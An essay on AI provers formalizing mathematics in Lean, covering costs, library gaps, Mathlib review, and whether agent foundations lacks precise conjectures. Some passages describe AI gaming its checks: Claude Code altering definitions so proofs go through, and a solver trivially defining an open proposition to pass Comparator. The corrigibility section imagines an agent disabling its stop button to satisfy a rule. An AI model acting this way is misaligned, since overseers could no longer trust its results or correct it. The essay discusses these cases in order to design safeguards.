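The provers improved quickly after that. Seed Prover led the competition in early June with 45 solved problems. On 23 November, Axiom Math's prover led LeanEval with 264, including the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture and John Milnor's discovery of a seven-dimensional sphere with an unusual smooth structure. The solved problems also include the odd order theorem in group theory, which took people six years to formalize in Coq. A prover could use the Coq proof as a plan, just as a Lean author could use the Isabelle formalization of much of the theory of MDPs.

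One of the 264 problems, particularly relevant to bounded reasoners, is to prove that some algorithm multiplies two whole numbers in time proportional to n log n, where n is the length of the input. The Lean statement uses Mathlib's machines with several stacks, which had almost no supporting lemmas. Axiom's prover completed the proof, which required counting the steps of a sophisticated algorithm, though a good library of such lemmas would surely have made it easier.

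Another problem required definitions as well as proofs. Mathlib lacked the *Jacobian* of a curve, a geometric object with a group structure. LeanEval's version leaves the definition as `sorry` and lists properties that the finished definition must have. This let the problem's author control what the definition meant without writing it. The prover had to fill in the definition and prove the properties. One of these is a universal property, which determines the Jacobian up to isomorphism whenever the curve has a suitable starting point.

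A researcher could use this method for the mixture environment from the last section, whose definition `mix` is still missing:

```lean
noncomputable def prob (μ : Env A O) : Hist A O → ENNReal
  | [] => 1
  | (a, o) :: h => prob μ h * μ h a o

noncomputable def mix (w : PMF ι) (ν : ι → Env A O) :
    Env A O := sorry

theorem prob_mix (w : PMF ι) (ν : ι → Env A O) (h : Hist A O) :
    prob (mix w ν) h = ∑' i, w i * prob (ν i) h := sorry
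```

Here `prob μ h` is the probability of the observations in `h` if the agent takes the actions in `h`. The theorem requires the mixture's probabilities to be the weighted average of its environments' probabilities. This fixes what `mix` predicts after every history to which the mixture gives nonzero probability, and the prover can choose any default for other histories. The researcher has to check only these few lines, however long the prover's definition is.

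The method works for objects that researchers can already describe by their properties, which covers values, posteriors and most of the inventory for AIXI. It is less convenient for a trader in logical induction, because the exact form of the trader's strategy matters.

A mathematician can also approve definitions one at a time. In a case study by Patel and colleagues, a mathematician described a proof about partitions (ways to write a number as a sum) in a few chat messages. Mathlib had partitions but not the diagrams and squares that the proof uses. GPT-5.5 built what it needed and completed the proof over three sessions. The mathematician confirmed every new core definition and sent 28 messages, most of them to confirm a definition or approach that the system had proposed. Only one step needed a substantial correction, because a sub-agent had proved a trivial restatement of an earlier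 lemma instead of its target.

### Lines, days and dollars

Clawristotle, a repository of research-level theorems that AI agents formalized under a mathematician's direction, gives unusually complete figures for two projects. One project proves that in any smooth steady state of the Vlasov–Maxwell–Landau equations, which describe a plasma, the particles' velocities follow the same bell-shaped distribution everywhere. The other proves Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a basic result of algebraic geometry.

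| | Plasma theorem | Vanishing theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of Lean | 10,445 | 5,061 |
| Time in 2026 | 1–10 March | 27 March – 1 May |
| Cost of AI use | about $6,300 | about $15,000 |
| Cost per line | $0.60 | $2.96 |

In both projects, a person chose the theorem, fixed the definitions and checked the final statement, while AI agents wrote the code and searched for proofs. Neither project contains `sorry`.

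At these rates, a library of 10,000 lines, roughly the size of Zhang's reinforcement learning library, would cost between $6,000 and $30,000. Zhang's library took three months of part-time work. The estimate is crude, since both projects used models from the spring of 2026 and formalized well-documented mathematics. Agent-foundations papers leave more implicit. In tests by Pan, Szegedy and colleagues, models wrote definitions far better after someone had made every hypothesis explicit, so a realistic budget would include a specialist's time to do this.

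The number of lines is a poor guide to how much work a result takes. The vanishing theorem needed about half as many lines as the plasma theorem, but it took 35 days, compared with ten for the plasma theorem, and cost more than twice as much.

Math Inc.'s system Gauss produced about 200,000 lines of Lean for sphere packing. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gauss built on a detailed plan prepared by people in dimension 8, but worked from the original paper in dimension 24. For a question in commutative algebra that D. D. Anderson posed in 2014, Ju and colleagues' own agents also found the proof themselves. One agent wrote it in ordinary mathematics and a second formalized it, filling gaps along the way, with essentially no human help.

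#### Twenty-six textbooks

Atlas, a library of textbook mathematics by Rammal and colleagues, is the largest of these experiments that has been described in detail. One agent read each book and planned the work, others wrote definitions and proofs, and others reviewed the results. Each book took about a week. People either did not intervene or sent a few messages of general advice a day. By May 2026 the system had formalized 2,855 of the 4,007 statements in 26 books and had written about 484,000 lines of Lean.

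Dividing the tokens spent on a book (the units of text that a model reads and writes) by the number of statements formalized gives a rough price for each success:

| Textbook | Statements formalized | Million tokens per success |
|---|---|---|
| Real Analysis | 175 of 177 | 3 |
| Theory of Probability | 84 of 100 | 38 |
| Theory of Computation | 84 of 118 | 43 |
| All 26 books | 2,855 of 4,007 | 64 |
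| Lie Groups | 74 of 185 | 613 |

Mathlib covers basic real analysis very well, and a statement about Lie groups cost about 180 times as much as one from the real analysis book. Part of the difference comes from harder proofs and from failed attempts, which the totals include. But Rammal and colleagues report that the hardest statements often needed infrastructure that Mathlib lacked and the book didn't develop in detail. They stopped work on a book when each further success required exponentially more computing. Missing libraries therefore made most theorems cost more and put some beyond the budget. The two books closest to agent foundations, on probability and computation, cost less than average.

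The strength of the model mattered too. Rammal and colleagues ran the same system on a combinatorics book with two models. When they stopped the comparison at 1.2 billion tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 had completed 92% of the statements and Gemini 3.1 Pro had completed 46%. Both started from the same version of the libraries, so only the model can explain the gap. Anyone who had tried only Gemini might have blamed Mathlib for failures that a better prover could avoid.

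### Comparison with a hand-written library

The best comparison from the mathematics of agent foundations is the Formalized Formal Logic project, where people formalized the incompleteness theorems and Solovay's theorem without AI between 2023 and 2025. The plasma theorem took only ten days, but that project could start from Mathlib's analysis library, while the logicians had to write their own definitions of formulas, deductions and theories.

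The two projects also had different aims. The plasma code has to prove one theorem, while the logic library provides a general interface for provability, which other researchers have since built on. Finding an interface that suits later users takes experience with several possible designs, and Lean's kernel can't check whether the chosen design is good.

Once that design existed, AI sped up the logic project as well, and Noguchi and Claude finished the classification theorem within weeks. This fits the bottleneck claim that proofs come quickly once there is a good library. The textbook and Nash results show that a prover can also succeed without the library, but it takes more work and the code is harder to reuse.

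### What generated code leaves undone

#### Reuse

LeanEval accepts any correct proof, and its organisers say they don't measure whether the code is readable or reusable. Four systems proved Nash's theorem, but a researcher who wants to use the theorem still needs a maintained library that states it in a convenient form.

Atlas is meant to be reused, with some success so far. Rammal and colleagues report in slides that code from the library helped them solve a LeanEval problem on Fourier series. They also say that the code isn't yet of Mathlib's quality and that the system formalized most books in isolation, so two books may define the same object separately. People still have to choose the order of the books and reconcile their conventions. This is a serious gap for agent foundations, because a theorem about a computable agent with a universal prior needs compatible probability, computability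 and complexity files.

Unusual definitions may also handicap the next prover. *TaoBench* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers mostly train and test provers on problems that use Mathlib's definitions, while frontier research often relies on custom ones. It measures how well provers handle definitions that differ from Mathlib's, using problems built from Terence Tao's textbook *Analysis I*.

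#### Acceptance into Mathlib

Mathlib's guide for contributors allows AI-written code only if contributors name the tools they used, explain how they used them, understand all the code and vouch for it. The guide says that, as of March 2026, AI-written code fell far short of Mathlib's standards for generality, fit with the rest of the library and ease of maintenance. It asks people who don't want to learn to write Lean by hand not to submit such code, because reviewing it takes more effort from the maintainers than the benefit to the library justifies.

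Mathlib's reviewers were already short of time. The library had just under 2,000 open submissions in September 2025, or about 70 for each of the 28 maintainers that Rothgang counted a year later. Other people can review submissions, but a maintainer always gives the final approval. In *Potentially useful results from an AI-assisted formalization*, Paris (February 2026) offered Mathlib's community a list of candidate results from about 28,800 lines of code that Claude agents had written, without claiming that the code was ready. Contributors are supposed to submit small pieces, so splitting that whole repository into 300-line submissions would add about 96 to the queue.

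Some of agent foundations may be outside Mathlib's scope. The guide suggests asking whether mathematics departments normally teach or study the material, and whether it interests the maintainers. Markov chains and the chain rule for KL divergence clearly qualify, but FairBot and AIXI probably don't. The guide recommends putting material that doesn't qualify in a separate repository that imports Mathlib. A sensible plan would be to submit the general lemmas to Mathlib slowly and keep everything about agents in the separate repository.

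#### Upkeep without human reviewers

Several projects avoid the review queue by having AI systems review contributions. In *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, the blogger thequantummilkman supports a proposal for a shared library that would accept any contribution that passes automatic checks, arguing that human review there would take time away from libraries like Mathlib.

Tau Ceti has stricter rules. AI reviewers apply criteria written by people, and look specifically for vacuous statements and definitions that don't mean what they should. A program checks every hour for a newer version of Mathlib, and AI workers repair whatever the update breaks. The number theory library AINTLIB has a similar arrangement on a smaller scale, in which one Claude agent assigns tasks and updates Mathlib while others tidy proofs, generalise lemmas and break up long arguments. This maintenance deals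 with much of the version trouble that affects abandoned Lean projects, as long as somebody keeps paying for the agents.

Reservoir's *TauCeti* lists nine packages that import the Tau Ceti library. One is the LeanEval benchmark, which now specifies a version of Tau Ceti alongside its version of Mathlib, according to LeanEval's *Lean Eval*.

Tau Ceti's developers won't submit its contents to Mathlib, though they invite Mathlib's contributors to adapt any of it. They concede that nobody should trust AI-written definitions at first, but they expect trust to grow as people audit the definitions and use them to prove further theorems, much as in ordinary mathematics.

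Tau Ceti's current *roadmaps*, the plans people write for the library, include partial differential equations, reductive groups and knot theory, but not probability, computability or game theory. Anyone can propose another roadmap, and the library's scope is roughly what graduate students in a subject would be expected to know, which would include the missing theory of Markov chains, POMDPs and oracle computation. Whoever writes such a roadmap could leave the Lean code to AI contributors, who normally pay for their own computing, but would need to know the subject well enough to choose the definitions and the theorems that would show those definitions work.

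## Whether precise conjectures are scarcer than libraries

Planning a library requires knowing which statements it should let people state formally. A competing view to the claim that libraries are the bottleneck is that agent foundations has few such statements. If so, researchers mainly lack good definitions and exact conjectures, and a better library would help them little.

### Concepts without agreed definitions

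Researchers often call the field pre-paradigmatic. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic* says they roughly agree on which phenomena they want to understand, but not on concepts or methods, so many of the Dovetail group's research problems consist of finding definitions. *Deconfusion*, from the same wiki, adds that researchers strongly expect certain formal objects to be definable but haven't yet managed to define them. An essay called *Agent foundations* argues that the field needs understanding rather than more data, because the answers already follow from what people know, much as the truth of a conjecture follows from axioms.

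One of the open questions in *We are confused about agency* is what it means for one system to reliably allow another to correct it. Researchers call such a system *corrigible*. A first attempt at a definition is easy to write in Lean, with the latest round of a history first:

```lean
def ObeysStop {A O : Type*} (stop : O) (halt : A)
    (π : List (A × O) → A) : Prop :=
  ∀ h a, π ((a, stop) :: h) = halt
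```

A policy satisfies this definition if it halts whenever it has just observed `stop`, but an agent that disables the stop button in advance can satisfy it too. A second definition could forbid the agent to change the probability that someone presses the button. But an agent would break that rule if it learned to make fewer mistakes and its operators therefore pressed the button in 2% of weeks instead of 10%. Mathlib can express both definitions, but neither is what people mean by corrigibility.

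### The Manifund proposal

The Manifund applicant who wants to formalize the mathematics of AI safety is a mathematician with some experience of Lean. The project would produce a public collection of "research snippets", each a theorem or conjecture with the context it needs. The work on a snippet goes as follows:

1. The applicant writes a short article in ordinary mathematics, containing only definitions and statements, and notes any differences from the source.
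2. The applicant writes a Lean target file that follows the article, with `sorry` in place of all but trivial proofs. The file includes *sanity-check lemmas*, simple facts that should hold if the definitions are right.
3. AI systems write most of the proofs in a separate solution file.
4. A program called Comparator checks that the solution proves the statements in the target file.

Readers can then judge the result from the article and the target file without reading any AI-written proofs. One reason for writing the statements by hand is that the applicant has seen Claude Code occasionally change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove.

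Comparator catches that kind of change. Lean's *Comparator* explains that the program compiles both files in a sandbox and checks that everything the theorem's statement relies on is identical in the two. It also checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and it passes the proof to Lean's kernel. The user still has to trust the target file and whatever that file imports.

Comparator offers much less protection if the target leaves a definition for the solver to fill in. The documentation gives an example about whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. The target leaves the proposition `ChallengeSolution` as `sorry` and requires a proof that the hypothesis is equivalent to it. The intended answer is `True` or `False`, but a solver can define `ChallengeSolution` as the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one step. Somebody therefore has to inspect every definition a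 solver supplies. The applicant would leave a definition open only if other statements in the file sufficiently determine its meaning.

The proposal's budget ranges from $7,000 for two months to $30,000 for six. The smaller budget allows $3,000 a month for salary and $200 for AI. At the cost per line of Clawristotle's two projects, $200 would buy roughly 70 to 330 lines, though a subscription may buy more. This is enough for short statements with manageable proofs, but not for a large library.

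Even the applicant thinks that good definitions are scarcer than proofs, and adds that nobody has a good mathematical definition of what it means for an AI system to be safe. Part of the case for going ahead anyway is that researchers could formalize conjectures now and apply a lot of AI computing time to them later, and would gain practice in writing statements that a less trustworthy AI system couldn't quietly alter.

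### Exact questions about AIXI

The scarcity view fits corrigibility better than it fits AIXI, the idealised agent that plans with a universal prior. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) states precisely how AIXI is optimal. No other agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior, though some may get more reward in a particular environment. Newer theorems are just as exact. Kim and Lee prove that if a policy eventually comes within ε of the optimal value in every environment of a class, it also does so in the mixture of those environments.

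The conjecture that AIXI eventually acts optimally in every computable environment was precise enough to refute. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* shows how a prior can keep AIXI from acting optimally. For a chosen policy π, the prior can give 95% of its weight to an environment that behaves like the real one while the agent follows π, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. If π earns an average reward of 0.1 per round and the maximum is 1, departing from π has an expected reward of at most 0.05 per round. The agent therefore keeps following π and never sees evidence that departing would have been safe.

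*Open problems in AIXI agent foundations*, a list by a doctoral student whom Marcus Hutter co-advised, shows how many questions of this kind remain and also where they run out:

| Question | Status on the list |
|---|---|
| At which level of the arithmetical hierarchy is AIXI, and is it complete for that level? | exact and open |
| How close to computable can a reflective oracle be? | exact and open |
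| Is there a martingale convergence theorem for semimeasures? | since answered |
| Is the universal prior an "ignorance prior"? | needs a formal argument |
| How should AIXI be part of the world it acts on? | not yet a list of explicit problems |

Several of the precisely stated questions need mathematics that Lean's libraries cover least. The first requires the arithmetical hierarchy for real-valued functions, and the list's author had found a technical fault in its published definition. The second requires reflective oracles, which the libraries lack.

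Work since then has made some informal questions exact. People often object that AIXI might drop an anvil on its own computer, because it doesn't regard itself as part of the world. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to state such objections formally and prove them, mainly for a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its observations. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces rewards with a general utility function on histories. An optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make little difference. Without continuity, an optimal policy may not exist, for the same reason that none existed for the agent that always gained by waiting one more round.

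Vanessa Kosoy's research programme is another candidate. According to a later review posted under *The learning theoretic agenda status 2023*, it has more "shovel-ready open problems than researchers". If so, people are the scarce resource, and provers could take over some of their work. But the post also contains a conjecture that Kosoy labels informal. It concerns agents in her framework for reasoning about the universe without privileging their own viewpoint. If two such agents start with similar priors and share most of their evidence, they should end up with similar beliefs. Somebody would have to define "similar" and "most" before a prover could work on the conjecture.

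Exact questions may also be about the wrong thing. AIXI Labs, a new safety organisation, believes that AI agents trained over long periods come to resemble some version of AIXI as they grow more powerful, but concedes that this claim needs more rigour. A commenter on its announcement finds it plausible that one can define a sequence of agents that converges to something like AIXI. A prover could work on that version of the claim. Whether the systems that companies train converge in this way is an empirical question, and the commenter sees little reason to think they do.

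There are enough exact questions about AIXI to justify a library for it, whatever the state of the rest of the field. Most questions about correction and trust, which matter more directly for safety, still lack definitions.

### Conjectures that fail once they are exact

A library could also help before the conjectures are ready, because trying to state an idea formally often reveals what is wrong with it. Kosoy's post includes an example of this that needed no computer. The conjecture was that if the same policy is optimal for two computable utility functions under AIXI's prior, the functions are *locally equivalent*, meaning that near any history, one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant.

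A reader asked whether one could change the utility of histories that the optimal policy never reaches. Kosoy agreed that this makes the conjecture false. For example, if the first action is left or right, two utility functions could both assign 1 to every history that starts with right. The first assigns half the discounted reward, which is at most 0.5, to each history that starts with left, and the second assigns 0. Going right is optimal for both. But near any history that starts with left, the first function varies and the second is constant, so they aren't locally equivalent. Another commenter then argued that a variant of the conjecture fails too.

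A definition can also make a claim empty. Theorists used to consider it a strength of AIXI that it is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* proves that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, even one that always takes the same action. For policies that don't randomise, the argument is that if a rival does better than π in some environment, the two must choose different actions after some history that both can reach. Some computable environment produces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse than π in that environment.

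People found both problems on paper. With a library, a researcher could use a prover to look for both a proof and a disproof of each new conjecture on the day it was written. They could also use it to check whether some absurd agent satisfies a proposed definition, as the button presser does here. This would catch missing assumptions and empty claims, but it wouldn't show that `ObeysStop` is a poor account of corrigibility unless somebody thought of the agent that disables the button.

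### Inspecting a definition once

Even an exact conjecture can lose its meaning on the way into Lean if the prover has to write the definitions. Consider the sentence "the agent has an optimal policy" and two definitions of a policy:

```lean
-- The action can depend on the whole history.
abbrev Policy (A O : Type*) := List (A × O) → A

-- The agent repeats one action forever.
abbrev FixedPolicy (A : Type*) := A

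theorem exists_best {A : Type*} [Finite A] [Nonempty A]
    (V : FixedPolicy A → ℝ) : ∃ π, ∀ π', V π' ≤ V π :=
  Finite.exists_max V
```

Here `V` is the value of a policy at the start. With the first definition, the sentence is true but takes work to prove, because there are infinitely many policies and the proof has to use discounting. With the second, there are only as many policies as actions, and any finite list of numbers has a largest one, so the sentence is true even if `V` has nothing to do with reward.

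In the earlier example with two slot machines and two rounds, the best fixed policy earns 1.2 on average, while the true optimum, which switches after a loss, earns 1.3. If a prover had called the second definition `Policy`, a hurried reader could easily miss the difference. A sanity-check lemma stating, for instance, that some policy acts differently after a win than after a loss would reveal it.

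If twenty conjectures use the same 200 lines of definitions, specialists have to read only those 200 lines, instead of the 4,000 they would have to read if a prover wrote its own definitions for each conjecture. Shared definitions are also better tested, because each theorem people prove about them is a chance to find a mistake.

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows how much time a vetted formal statement can save. Levent Alpöge released a proof with 17 million lines of Lean on 20 November 2026, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, so the volunteers only had to confirm that the code proved that exact statement and that the proof was valid. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for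 the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one independent kernel checked the exported proof in under 28 minutes. The statement came from a project, described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), that also proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which is a good test of the definitions behind the statement.

OpenAI had no such statement to aim at when it proved the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (3 November 2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues were still checking whether the proof's definitions matched the standard ones. By 25 November, Douglas and colleagues had finished checking and reported that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills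 theory. They wrote stronger tests, which OpenAI's submission passed.

Other statements take even more reading. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. Axiom's theorem on the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in Tau Ceti, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the sporadic groups. The best evidence that this statement is right is that a prover proved it. Such evidence would be weak for an open conjecture in agent foundations, because nobody knows in advance whether the intended statement is true.

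Code written for a single proof may never get a second user who would notice its faults. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, recall that the team working on sphere packing in eight dimensions tried to clean up Math Inc.'s AI-written proof, then decided it was easier to throw the code away and start again. Sharing definitions carries a risk too, since a mistake in one affects every theorem that uses it. Mathlib's `TuringDegree`, which includes partial functions, is an example. But one correction fixes the definition for everyone, and Lean identifies the proofs that no longer work.

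### Predictions for a precise conjecture

Suppose researchers give a strong prover the same precise conjecture twice, with the same budget. In the first run it has Mathlib and the conjecture in ordinary mathematics. In the second it also has a Lean statement and a library of tested definitions and basic lemmas. The four explanations predict different results:

| Main obstacle | Without the library | With the library |
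|---|---|---|
| Missing libraries | the prover fails or needs a far larger budget | it often finds a proof or disproof |
| Weak provers | it fails | it still fails, at the hard step of the argument |
| Unfaithful statements | it proves something, often not the conjecture | specialists still often find that the statement is wrong |
| Too few precise conjectures | it often finds a proof or disproof | it often finds a proof or disproof |

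The reason for the last row is that the scarcity view is about how many precise conjectures there are, and this conjecture is already precise. A test of that view would start before the prover is run, by asking specialists for, say, thirty exact open conjectures. If they could produce only five, that would be better evidence for scarcity than any result the prover got on those five.

One conjecture wouldn't be enough to choose between the explanations, because it might be very hard. With thirty, researchers could compare success rates. They would also have to read every statement from the first run, or they might count a theorem about `FixedPolicy` as a success.

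A third run would separate a library's definitions from its lemmas by giving the prover the checked statement and the definitions it needs, but no lemmas about them. The Riemann hypothesis is roughly such a case. Alpöge's code depends directly only on Mathlib, so it had to supply everything else, and it is about seven times as long as Mathlib. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem produced 13 million lines in 11 days. Systems that can write this much may not need people to prepare basic lemmas, though both projects could build on Mathlib's extensive number theory. Such systems would still need someone to settle what the statement means.

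Researchers could make part of the comparison with LeanEval by running one version of a prover on the same problems with and without modules imported from Lean Pool. LeanEval now allows these imports, which the solvers of Nash's theorem couldn't use in the spring. However, most of LeanEval's problems have published proofs, so the results would be better evidence of how much a library helps in formalizing a known argument than of how much it helps in finding a new one.
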